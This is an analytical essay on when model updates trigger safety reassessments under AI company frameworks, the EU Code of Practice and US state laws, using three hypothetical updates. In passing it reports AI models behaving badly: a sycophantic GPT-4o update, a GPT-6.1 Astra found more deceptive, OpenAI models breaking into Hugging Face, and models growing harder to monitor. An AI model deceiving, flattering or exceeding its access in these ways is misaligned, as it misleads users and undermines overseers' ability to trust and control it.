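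The latest version appears to be 3.4, effective July 8. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, on average one every 34 days, so its policy was changing slightly faster than its models. Most of the revisions were small, but version 3.3 altered the rule for analysing individual models between Risk Reports. Under the current wording, Anthropic must publish such an analysis in either of these cases:

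| Model | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed | When Anthropic releases it |
| Internal | Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed | Within 30 days of the determination |

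The policy gives no number or test for "significantly". If the word meant a large rise on Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have qualified and Opus 4.7 would not. But a general index could miss a jump in one dangerous skill, so Anthropic would have good reason not to use it alone.

Anthropic compares a new model with the last one covered by a published analysis, which can appear in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. The policy sets no minimum depth for this analysis, so even a brief one can reset the comparison. If Anthropic published a brief analysis with each of five point releases, it would compare each release only with its immediate predecessor. None might be significantly more capable than the one before, even if the fifth was far ahead of the first. Without those analyses, each release would be compared with the original model, and the accumulated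 gain would count.

The trigger also determines when Anthropic must publish something rather than when it must test. The policy does imply some testing of every public model, because Risk Reports must include capability and alignment evaluations for each model they cover. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and it can release a minor update before finishing a Risk Report.

An Anthropic model could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date would miss the report, and the next one could come six months after the first. Anthropic could release several more models during those seven months. It normally publishes a system card with a major release, which shortens the gap in practice, but the policy explicitly separates Risk Reports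 from individual releases.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants Risk Reports to meet a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards and to remain useful for several months. Its experience with the old three-month deadline lends some support to this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports also cover internal models if Anthropic decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considers flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the policy change broke promises that people had based important decisions on. The loss of the fourfold trigger is a small part of his complaint, but without the trigger, outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic has broken its own rule.

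### Who makes the decision

Company leaders make the decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then send the Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with powers over the company's governance.

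Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create similar risks. The trust can also request an external review. Otherwise, a full external review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the reviewers don't judge whether its conclusions were right.

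It isn't entirely clear who now does the underlying work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Either way, a rule that uses words such as "plausible" and "unexpectedly" depends heavily on the people who interpret it.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. An outside evaluator with enough access could check which updates Anthropic had classed as minor, which readers of its published reports can't do.

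Anthropic has also added controls that apply before release. In November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training, and checks whether they would make a model's behaviour harder to monitor. A new training method can therefore trigger a review before the updated model exists. Here too, Anthropic decides which advances count as significant.

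### Updates that change behaviour without adding capability

Most of these triggers depend on capability, so they would have missed some of the best-known failures. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The update brought no known jump in dangerous capability, and sycophancy isn't one of the framework's tracked risks, so OpenAI could have followed the framework fully and still released the model.

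GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. The framework lists "value alignment" as a possible protection against a misaligned model, and this includes evidence that the model shows little deception. An update could undermine that evidence by making the model more deceptive, even if it didn't make the model more capable. OpenAI would then have grounds to review its safeguards, but it would first have to run a propensity evaluation, and none of the framework's four examples clearly requires one after an incremental update.

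Anthropic's rule for public models has a similar gap. The published analysis must discuss how a new model's capabilities and propensities affect earlier conclusions, but only greater capability triggers the analysis, so a model that was equally capable but much less honest would not require one. The rule for internal models is broader because it refers to the risk itself, so it could cover the less honest model if Anthropic's staff also used that model.

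These gaps are partly deliberate. The policies are meant to prevent catastrophes, and both companies handle other harms through separate processes, such as the launch checks that OpenAI expanded after the GPT-4o incident. An update that doesn't trigger the catastrophic-risk policy may still get other safety tests.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind also replaced its sixfold trigger. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, and a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company gives no figure for either condition. The conditions are circular in the same way as OpenAI's, but they don't require the gain to be unexpected.

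Amazon's February 2025 framework requires the company to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its capabilities. Because a possible gain is enough, Amazon can apply the rule by looking at what it plans to change, without first measuring a gain, but it still has to decide which updates are major.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, comes closest to giving everything a light test first. The company checks its most advanced models on general skills, such as reasoning and software engineering, during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. It repeats the check at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Models that perform at frontier level then get a deeper assessment of specific dangerous capabilities. Of all these rules, the six-monthly check is the most likely to catch gradual change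 in a model whose name stays the same.

Meta's framework from the same month applies to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones available. It would not cover an update to a weaker model unless the update raised the model to that level. This threshold rises as competitors' models improve.

xAI put more emphasis on pass marks. Its August 2025 framework set a target of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Clear pass marks make a result easier to judge, but they don't determine whether xAI has to rerun the test after an edit like the one that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts.

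### How the policies treat updates A, B and C

Whether Update A, the new post-training that adds three points to a coding score, triggers full testing depends mostly on how much it changes the model. None of the three policies includes a rule for deciding this from a benchmark gain. For OpenAI, the decision also depends on whether it calls the result a frontier model or an incremental update, so two companies could treat identical training differently because they label releases differently.

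The rewritten system prompt in Update B would probably not trigger a full assessment under any developer's policy. Anthropic's one relevant commitment applies to safeguards described in a Risk Report. The company must keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. This could cover an edit that removed a safety instruction, but the company would usually report the edit in a later Risk Report, possibly months later.

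The policies differ most on Update C, which adds tools and a longer running time. OpenAI's framework explicitly mentions significant new features. Anthropic's rule for public models applies when the company deploys a model, and it is unclear whether giving an existing model more tools counts as deployment. Its rules for internal models depend more on how the models are used. Any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research must appear in a Risk Report.

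In the table, "no answer" marks a point that the policy leaves open. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which may require an assessment where OpenAI's own framework does not.

| Update | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new post-training, coding score up three points | Yes if it counts as a new frontier model. If it is an incremental update, only after an "unexpectedly significant" gain. No answer on how large that is. | No separate analysis unless Anthropic finds it "significantly more capable". The next Risk Report would cover it. No answer on how large the gain must be. | Only if the gain in performance is material or the new capabilities are meaningful. No answer on how large that is. |
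| B: rewritten system prompt, same weights | Probably not. No answer on when a new prompt would make the earlier safety reports inapplicable. | Probably not. Anthropic would have to report a noteworthy change to a safeguard described in a Risk Report. | Probably not. No answer on whether a new prompt creates a new version. |
| C: new tools and longer running time, same weights | Probably yes, if the new features mean that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. | No answer for a public model. An internal model used for large-scale autonomous research must appear in a Risk Report. | Possibly. No answer on whether abilities that come from tools count as the model's own. |

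## Which changes trigger a full reassessment under European Union rules?

A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment before it first releases a frontier model, and again before shipping any change that materially undermines its case for accepting the model's risks. Unlike most company triggers, this one covers changes in behaviour, tools and running time as well as capability. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material.

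### How the law, the guidelines and the code fit together

The AI Act places extra legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

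The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its interpretation of the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The detailed rules on updates are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the Commission published in July 2025 and which contains ten safety and security commitments. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

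Meta still has to obey the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that companies outside the code must show how they comply by other means and may face more requests for information. The Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code and may reduce a fine for those that do.

### When later training creates a new model

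Under the guidelines, a developer never creates a new model by further training its own. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes any further development by the same company. The draft guidelines had allowed a developer's modification of its own model to count as a new model, but the Commission dropped this from the final version.

A point release may not trigger the code's automatic full assessment, which applies before a company places a model on the market. In EU law, that means making the model available there for the first time. Suppose a developer gives the base model behind version 5.1 new post-training and sells the result as 5.2. The automatic requirement doesn't apply because the model is already on the market. It would apply if 5.2 had a new base model. Distilled models are harder to classify. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques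 that make a model's boundaries unclear, but a distilled model may have had its own large pre-training run.

The developer must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including after its first release. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with systemic risk.

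The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this threshold. The threshold is also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned with fine-tuning that would have taken a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. The Commission could still act on a smaller modification, because the threshold is only indicative. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own interface, the Commission may treat the developer as the modifier, because the developer controls the weights.

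### Light evaluations at chosen trigger points

Each signatory must adopt a framework for managing systemic risk. Measure 1.2 of the code also requires it to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. The signatory chooses these points and justifies them in its framework. It can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power available for each task or the tools a model can use.

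Light evaluations don't have to meet the code's standards for full ones. In a full evaluation, the developer must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out the model's abilities and test its safeguards under attack. The developer must usually involve outside evaluators too, and the code's guideline of 20 business days applies.

If the light tests give worrying results, the developer must broaden its assessment or carry out the full process. This largely avoids the circularity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the developer tests at planned points and doesn't have to notice a large gain first. But the choice of points matters, because testing every release would catch changes that testing only after a fourfold increase in training compute would miss. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, receives each framework without redactions and can question the choice.

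### What triggers the full process

The full process has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again.

After the first release, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its safety report, and to repeat the full process, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

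- a condition that the developer had said would defeat its justification has come true
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (the tools and resources it can use) have changed materially, for example through post-training, new tools or more computing power for each task
- people are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into materially different products
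- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

Including propensities fills a gap in the company policies, because a model that became much more deceptive, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, could trigger a full reassessment without any gain in capability. The last two grounds don't require an update. OpenAI had grounds to reassess its models after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even if it never changed them again.

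When a deliberate change triggers the process, the developer must complete both the assessment and the updated report before making the change available. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them. This would presumably apply to a serving bug like those Anthropic found in 2025, since a developer can't assess an unintended change in advance.

The code doesn't define "materially", but two other provisions limit the developer's discretion. In its original report, the developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If it listed a score above 60% on a hacking test, it could hardly dismiss a later score of 62% as immaterial. The developer must also include a safety margin that allows for possible capability improvements after the assessment. Depending on its size, this margin might cover several small updates or not even one.

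A full reassessment can also be much shorter than the original, because the developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For example, it could reuse its analysis of how attackers might obtain a pathogen and run new tests only on the abilities that the update might have changed.

### Six-monthly reports and their deadlines

The safety report, called a Model Report, goes to the AI Office. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send an updated report at least every six months, based on the full process. There are three exceptions:

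- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

The first exception is narrow because even a small change rules it out. The second could apply often, since OpenAI usually releases new text models less than a month apart. But it is unclear whether a more capable point release on the same base would count as a separate model. The guidelines treat it as the same model, while the code's glossary treats each version separately when comparing models.

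A developer must give the AI Office access to the first report by the time the model reaches the market, and to an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. It can deliver either report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A developer that does so must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

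This extension applies to the paperwork, not to the assessment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 19 days after Astra, so a full report delayed by the maximum of 15 business days (about three weeks) could arrive after the next model had launched.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the code relaxes some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for the relaxed duties on biological risk but not on cyberattacks.

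A reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have completed the full process with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have received its report. The developer must know enough about the reference model to judge it properly. The code assumes this is true of the developer's own models. A rival's model normally won't qualify unless the developer has its weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

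The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

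The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. This is hard to do with a light benchmark, which may be too imprecise to distinguish a negligible difference from an important one.

A model that meets the conditions doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk before release, and the developer doesn't have to give independent researchers special access to it afterwards. The developer may also be able to skip the six-monthly report and the public summary, but still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. For a company in a hurry, skipping outside evaluation is probably the most valuable part of the exemption, because the company can't control outside evaluators' schedules.

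If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. At OpenAI's median pace, a developer could release seven more models in that time. It might also have withdrawn the exempted model by then. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than four months after releasing it.

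### Can each update be compared only with the last?

Small gains could add up unnoticed if each update is compared only with its predecessor, as they could under Anthropic's policy. If a developer treats one point on a biology benchmark as negligible, five updates that each gain a point would all avoid a full reassessment, even though the fifth scores five points above the original model.

The code seems to rule out this kind of chain. A newer reference model must have completed the full process. The passage on losing a reference describes exempted models as having skipped or reduced parts of that process, which suggests that they haven't completed it and so can't serve as references.

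However, the code doesn't explicitly prohibit a chain. A developer could argue that an exempted model has completed everything the process required, because the rule on outside evaluation contains its own exception. That argument is weaker because it leaves the passage about unfinished work hard to explain. Samwald and colleagues also state that readers should interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a chain would let risk build up unexamined.

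A developer may start a new comparison by putting an update through the full process, including outside evaluation. This takes much more work than the brief analysis that is enough under Anthropic's policy.

The provision for older models is more lenient. Claude Opus 4, for instance, was on the market before the code was published, so it could be a reference without having been through the process. But few frontier updates would score as low as a model from May 2025, so the provision probably helps mainly with small or specialised models.

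### How the code treats updates A, B and C

Update A adds new post-training to the same base model, so it doesn't automatically need a full assessment. Its three-point gain in coding doesn't determine whether it needs one. The developer has to consider whether hacking skills or behaviour changed materially, but the code requires a light evaluation only if the update falls at one of the developer's trigger points. If better hacking skills triggered the full process, the developer could still claim the exemption for biological risk.

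Update B would usually need no full assessment. The Model Report must include the system prompt, so the AI Office should know the old instructions, but most rewrites wouldn't undermine the case for accepting the risks. A prompt like the one that led Grok to praise Hitler might undermine it, because the prompt could materially change the model's propensities in use, and the code includes hateful and radicalising content among the risks a developer should consider.

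Update C is the clearest case, because the code lists both new tools and more computing power per task as examples of changes that can trigger the full process. If a larger token limit improved a model's hacking as much as it did in AISI's tests, the developer could hardly call the change immaterial and would have to finish the assessment before launch.

Outsiders usually can't check whether a developer has done this. For example, the public can't tell from the "dots" appendix to Astra's system card whether OpenAI also updated its Model Report or decided that the change wasn't material.

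### OpenAI's version of the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. OpenAI wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of several laws and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, practices. The newer document has a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But its wording on updates is looser than the code's in several places.

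| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Light evaluations | Required at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |
| Changes to how a model is used | Any material change can be grounds for a new report | OpenAI's example is a change that materially increases risk |
| Deliberate material change | Full process and updated report before the change ships | Report updated after an assessment, with no stated deadline |
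| Six-monthly duty | Send an updated report unless an exception applies | Determine whether an update is necessary |
| First exception | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |

The difference in the last row could matter if an update made a model more deceptive but no more capable. That update would not qualify for the code's first exception, but OpenAI could still use its own version. The unredacted framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter, and the public summary doesn't release the company from the code it signed.

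The gap is larger for harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code requires measurable risk levels for all four. OpenAI publishes levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and considers monitoring after launch a better protection than testing before it. An update that made a model more manipulative might therefore reach users before OpenAI measured the change.

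### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, far more than testing an update would cost.

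The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

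In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on their recent safety incidents. According to a report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about claims that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Both questions are relevant to Measure 7.6, because an incident or a weaker safeguard can undermine an earlier assessment.

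Official guidance has mostly covered other parts of the code. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes an AI Office report, published on August 3, about a meeting with signatories. The office explained that developers can use data on how people use a model in their risk assessments. It also said that developers can use "marginal risk" clauses, which let them accept a danger because similar models already pose it, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

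The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who manages risk inside a company. Under the code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This could affect decisions about updates, because a head of product has an interest in finding that a change is immaterial. None of this guidance specifies how large a change must be to count as material.

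### Criticism from industry and civil society

Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that steps that slow approvals could hold back AI in Europe. His objection could apply to the rule that a developer must finish its assessment before shipping a material change, since a full round of tests can take longer than the gap between releases. The objection is weaker for minor updates, which may need only a light evaluation or none.

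Critics in civil society think developers have too much freedom. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them. For updates, the classification could show which trigger points each developer chose and which changes it considered material.

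GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a similar problem with biological risk. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. They have also less consistently addressed trusted-access programmes, which may give approved users a version with fewer safeguards. Opening such a programme can change a model's risks considerably without any new training.

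The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy non-profits, also object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Verification would matter especially for updates that a developer classifies as immaterial, because the AI Office might receive no new report on them.

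## Which changes trigger duties under American and other laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. None of the laws defines "substantially modified" or requires a particular test for an update. Instead, large developers must write down their own trigger and follow it.

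### What California requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so the law still covers a point release of such a model even if the release's own post-training was small.

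California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Because the developer can publish on launch day, outsiders may have no time to read the report before the model is in use.

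A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how it decides when a model has been substantially modified enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports too, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they make that decision.

California could have borrowed a definition from an earlier state law. According to the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, that law requires developers to document their training data when they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one. It defines such a modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The definition would not have settled every case, since "materially" is also vague, but it would have made clear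 that new post-training can count.

Reports on internal use are due at set intervals, regardless of when models are released. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release three or four new text models between summaries.

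### Does a duty to publish create a duty to test?

SB 53 doesn't directly require a developer to test a modified model. The transparency report must summarise the assessments the developer made under its framework. If the framework doesn't require a new assessment of a minor update, the developer could presumably report that, or rely on results from an earlier version.

However, a large developer must comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise to test certain updates becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

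This gives developers a reason to make vague promises. The state's attorney general can check whether a company kept a promise to run a named set of tests whenever it changes a model's weights, but a promise to test "significant" changes is much harder to enforce. California would probably hold OpenAI to its Frontier Governance Framework, which makes light evaluations of updated models optional.

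A developer can also change its trigger, but if it materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely and reasonably misjudged an update as minor would therefore have a defence if accused of misleading the public.

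### How New York and Illinois differ

New York took its rule on updates from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended law in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The original version did not require a transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment added that requirement, modelling it on SB 53 and using the same trigger.

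Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which again uses almost the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
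| Report on an update | If "substantially modified" | If "substantially modified" | If "substantially modified", with machine-readable summaries |
| Who can check or change the developer's reading of that phrase | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; a state office can also make rules | Attorney general, in court; a yearly auditor also checks compliance |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts |
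| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York has the best chance of making the trigger clearer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law. The office could use those rules to list changes that always count as substantial. It may also consider additional reporting requirements, and it can recommend amendments in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028.

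California's own review may not clarify what "substantially modified" means. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three definitions that the department must consider: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update them, aiming for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. "Substantially modified" would benefit from such a definition, but it isn't on the list. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations.

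Lawyers disagree about when developers must start publishing Illinois's transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets that date for the framework and the audit and sets no date for the reports, so the reports may be required when the act takes effect in 2027. The start date will matter little to a developer that already has to publish the same information in California.

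Under New York and Illinois law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to trusted partners can therefore require a report if the partners are mostly using the model rather than testing it.

### Does an annual audit make each release easier?

From 2028, Illinois's act will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to review whether they have complied with its rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. A developer must still publish a report for each substantially modified model, even if it is released between audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement. California's legislators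 removed one from SB 53 before passing it. The audits would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

The audit's cost does not rise in proportion to the number of releases. OpenAI introduces new text models on about 13 days a year, and one audit would cover all of those releases without the auditor having to test any of the models. But the developer will need to record why it classed each update, including unannounced ones, as substantial or not, because the auditor can ask for any material reasonably necessary to check compliance.

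That record could be the audit's main contribution to oversight of updates. The developer must describe in its framework how it identifies a substantial modification, and it must follow the framework. An auditor can compare the written criterion with a sample of actual decisions, which outsiders can't do now. The audit report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

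An audit can't prevent a mistake before launch. If a developer wrongly classed an update as minor in January, the public might not find out for more than a year, and the developer might have withdrawn the model by then. The framework also limits what an auditor can find, because almost any decision complies if the framework requires only that the company use its judgement.

Auditors may also compete with testers for staff. The act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and METR already struggles to find enough qualified researchers. Unless more people enter the field, auditing could take some staff away from testing.

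Another Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would waive some requirements when the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, between the new model and one it has already evaluated. This resembles the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, except that the EU code also requires benchmark results.

### Updates A, B and C under the three laws

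The three laws share their wording on updates, so each hypothetical update should get the same answer in every state.

Update A, new post-training that adds three points to a coding score, produces a modified version of the model. Whether the modification is substantial depends on the developer's own criterion. If the developer gives the new version its own name, it will probably publish a system card anyway, which would meet the duty to report. It could also release the same weights under the old name and decide that three points are too few to need a report. The laws require new tests only if the developer's framework requires them.

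Update B probably triggers no duties, because the laws define a frontier model by how much computing its training took, and rewriting a system prompt involves no training. The exception would be an edit that removed a protection the developer had promised in its framework. The company could then be in breach of the framework even though it had released no modified model. A prompt like the one that led Grok to praise Hitler would be unlikely to fall under this exception, because the laws cover catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

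The biggest gap in the laws concerns Update C, which leaves the weights alone but adds tools and a longer running time. Such changes can greatly increase what a model achieves, as AISI found when it raised the token limit in its hacking tests. But the laws refer to a modified version of the *model*, and they treat combining a model with other software as one way to use it, which suggests that the software isn't part of the model. A developer would therefore have a good argument that no report is due. A court could still decide, based on the effect of the change, that the model people use is substantially different, but the text doesn't require that reading.

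### Who has more to fear from vague wording?

Developers change models constantly, sometimes under the same name, and a state could decide after the fact that one of those routine changes required a report. Their safest response would be to publish something for every change to the weights. That would take little work if it meant adding a few paragraphs to an existing system card, but much more if regulators came to expect new red-teaming or human studies behind every report.

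Critics worry instead that developers will label large changes minor. Developers could do this by mistake, as OpenAI did when it judged the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be a subtle one. Sycophancy isn't a catastrophic risk under these laws, but a developer could similarly misjudge an update's effect on hacking or deception, particularly if it hadn't tested for that effect.

The current texts favour developers. A large developer writes the criterion, applies it and can revise it. If it wrongly decides that an update is minor, outsiders may have no public document to challenge. The maximum penalties are also small compared with the value of a launch. In the earlier invented example, a four-week delay cost about $15 million in sales, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation.

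Precise rules also have risks. A state could require a report after any change to a model's weights, which would be easy to check but would miss updates that only add new tools. It could instead require a report after a set gain on a benchmark, but developers would have to run the benchmark on every update, and they could avoid the trigger by improving skills the benchmark didn't measure. Rules from New York's office could combine several conditions and be revised as models change, which is difficult to do in a statute.

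### SB 1047 and the case for a number

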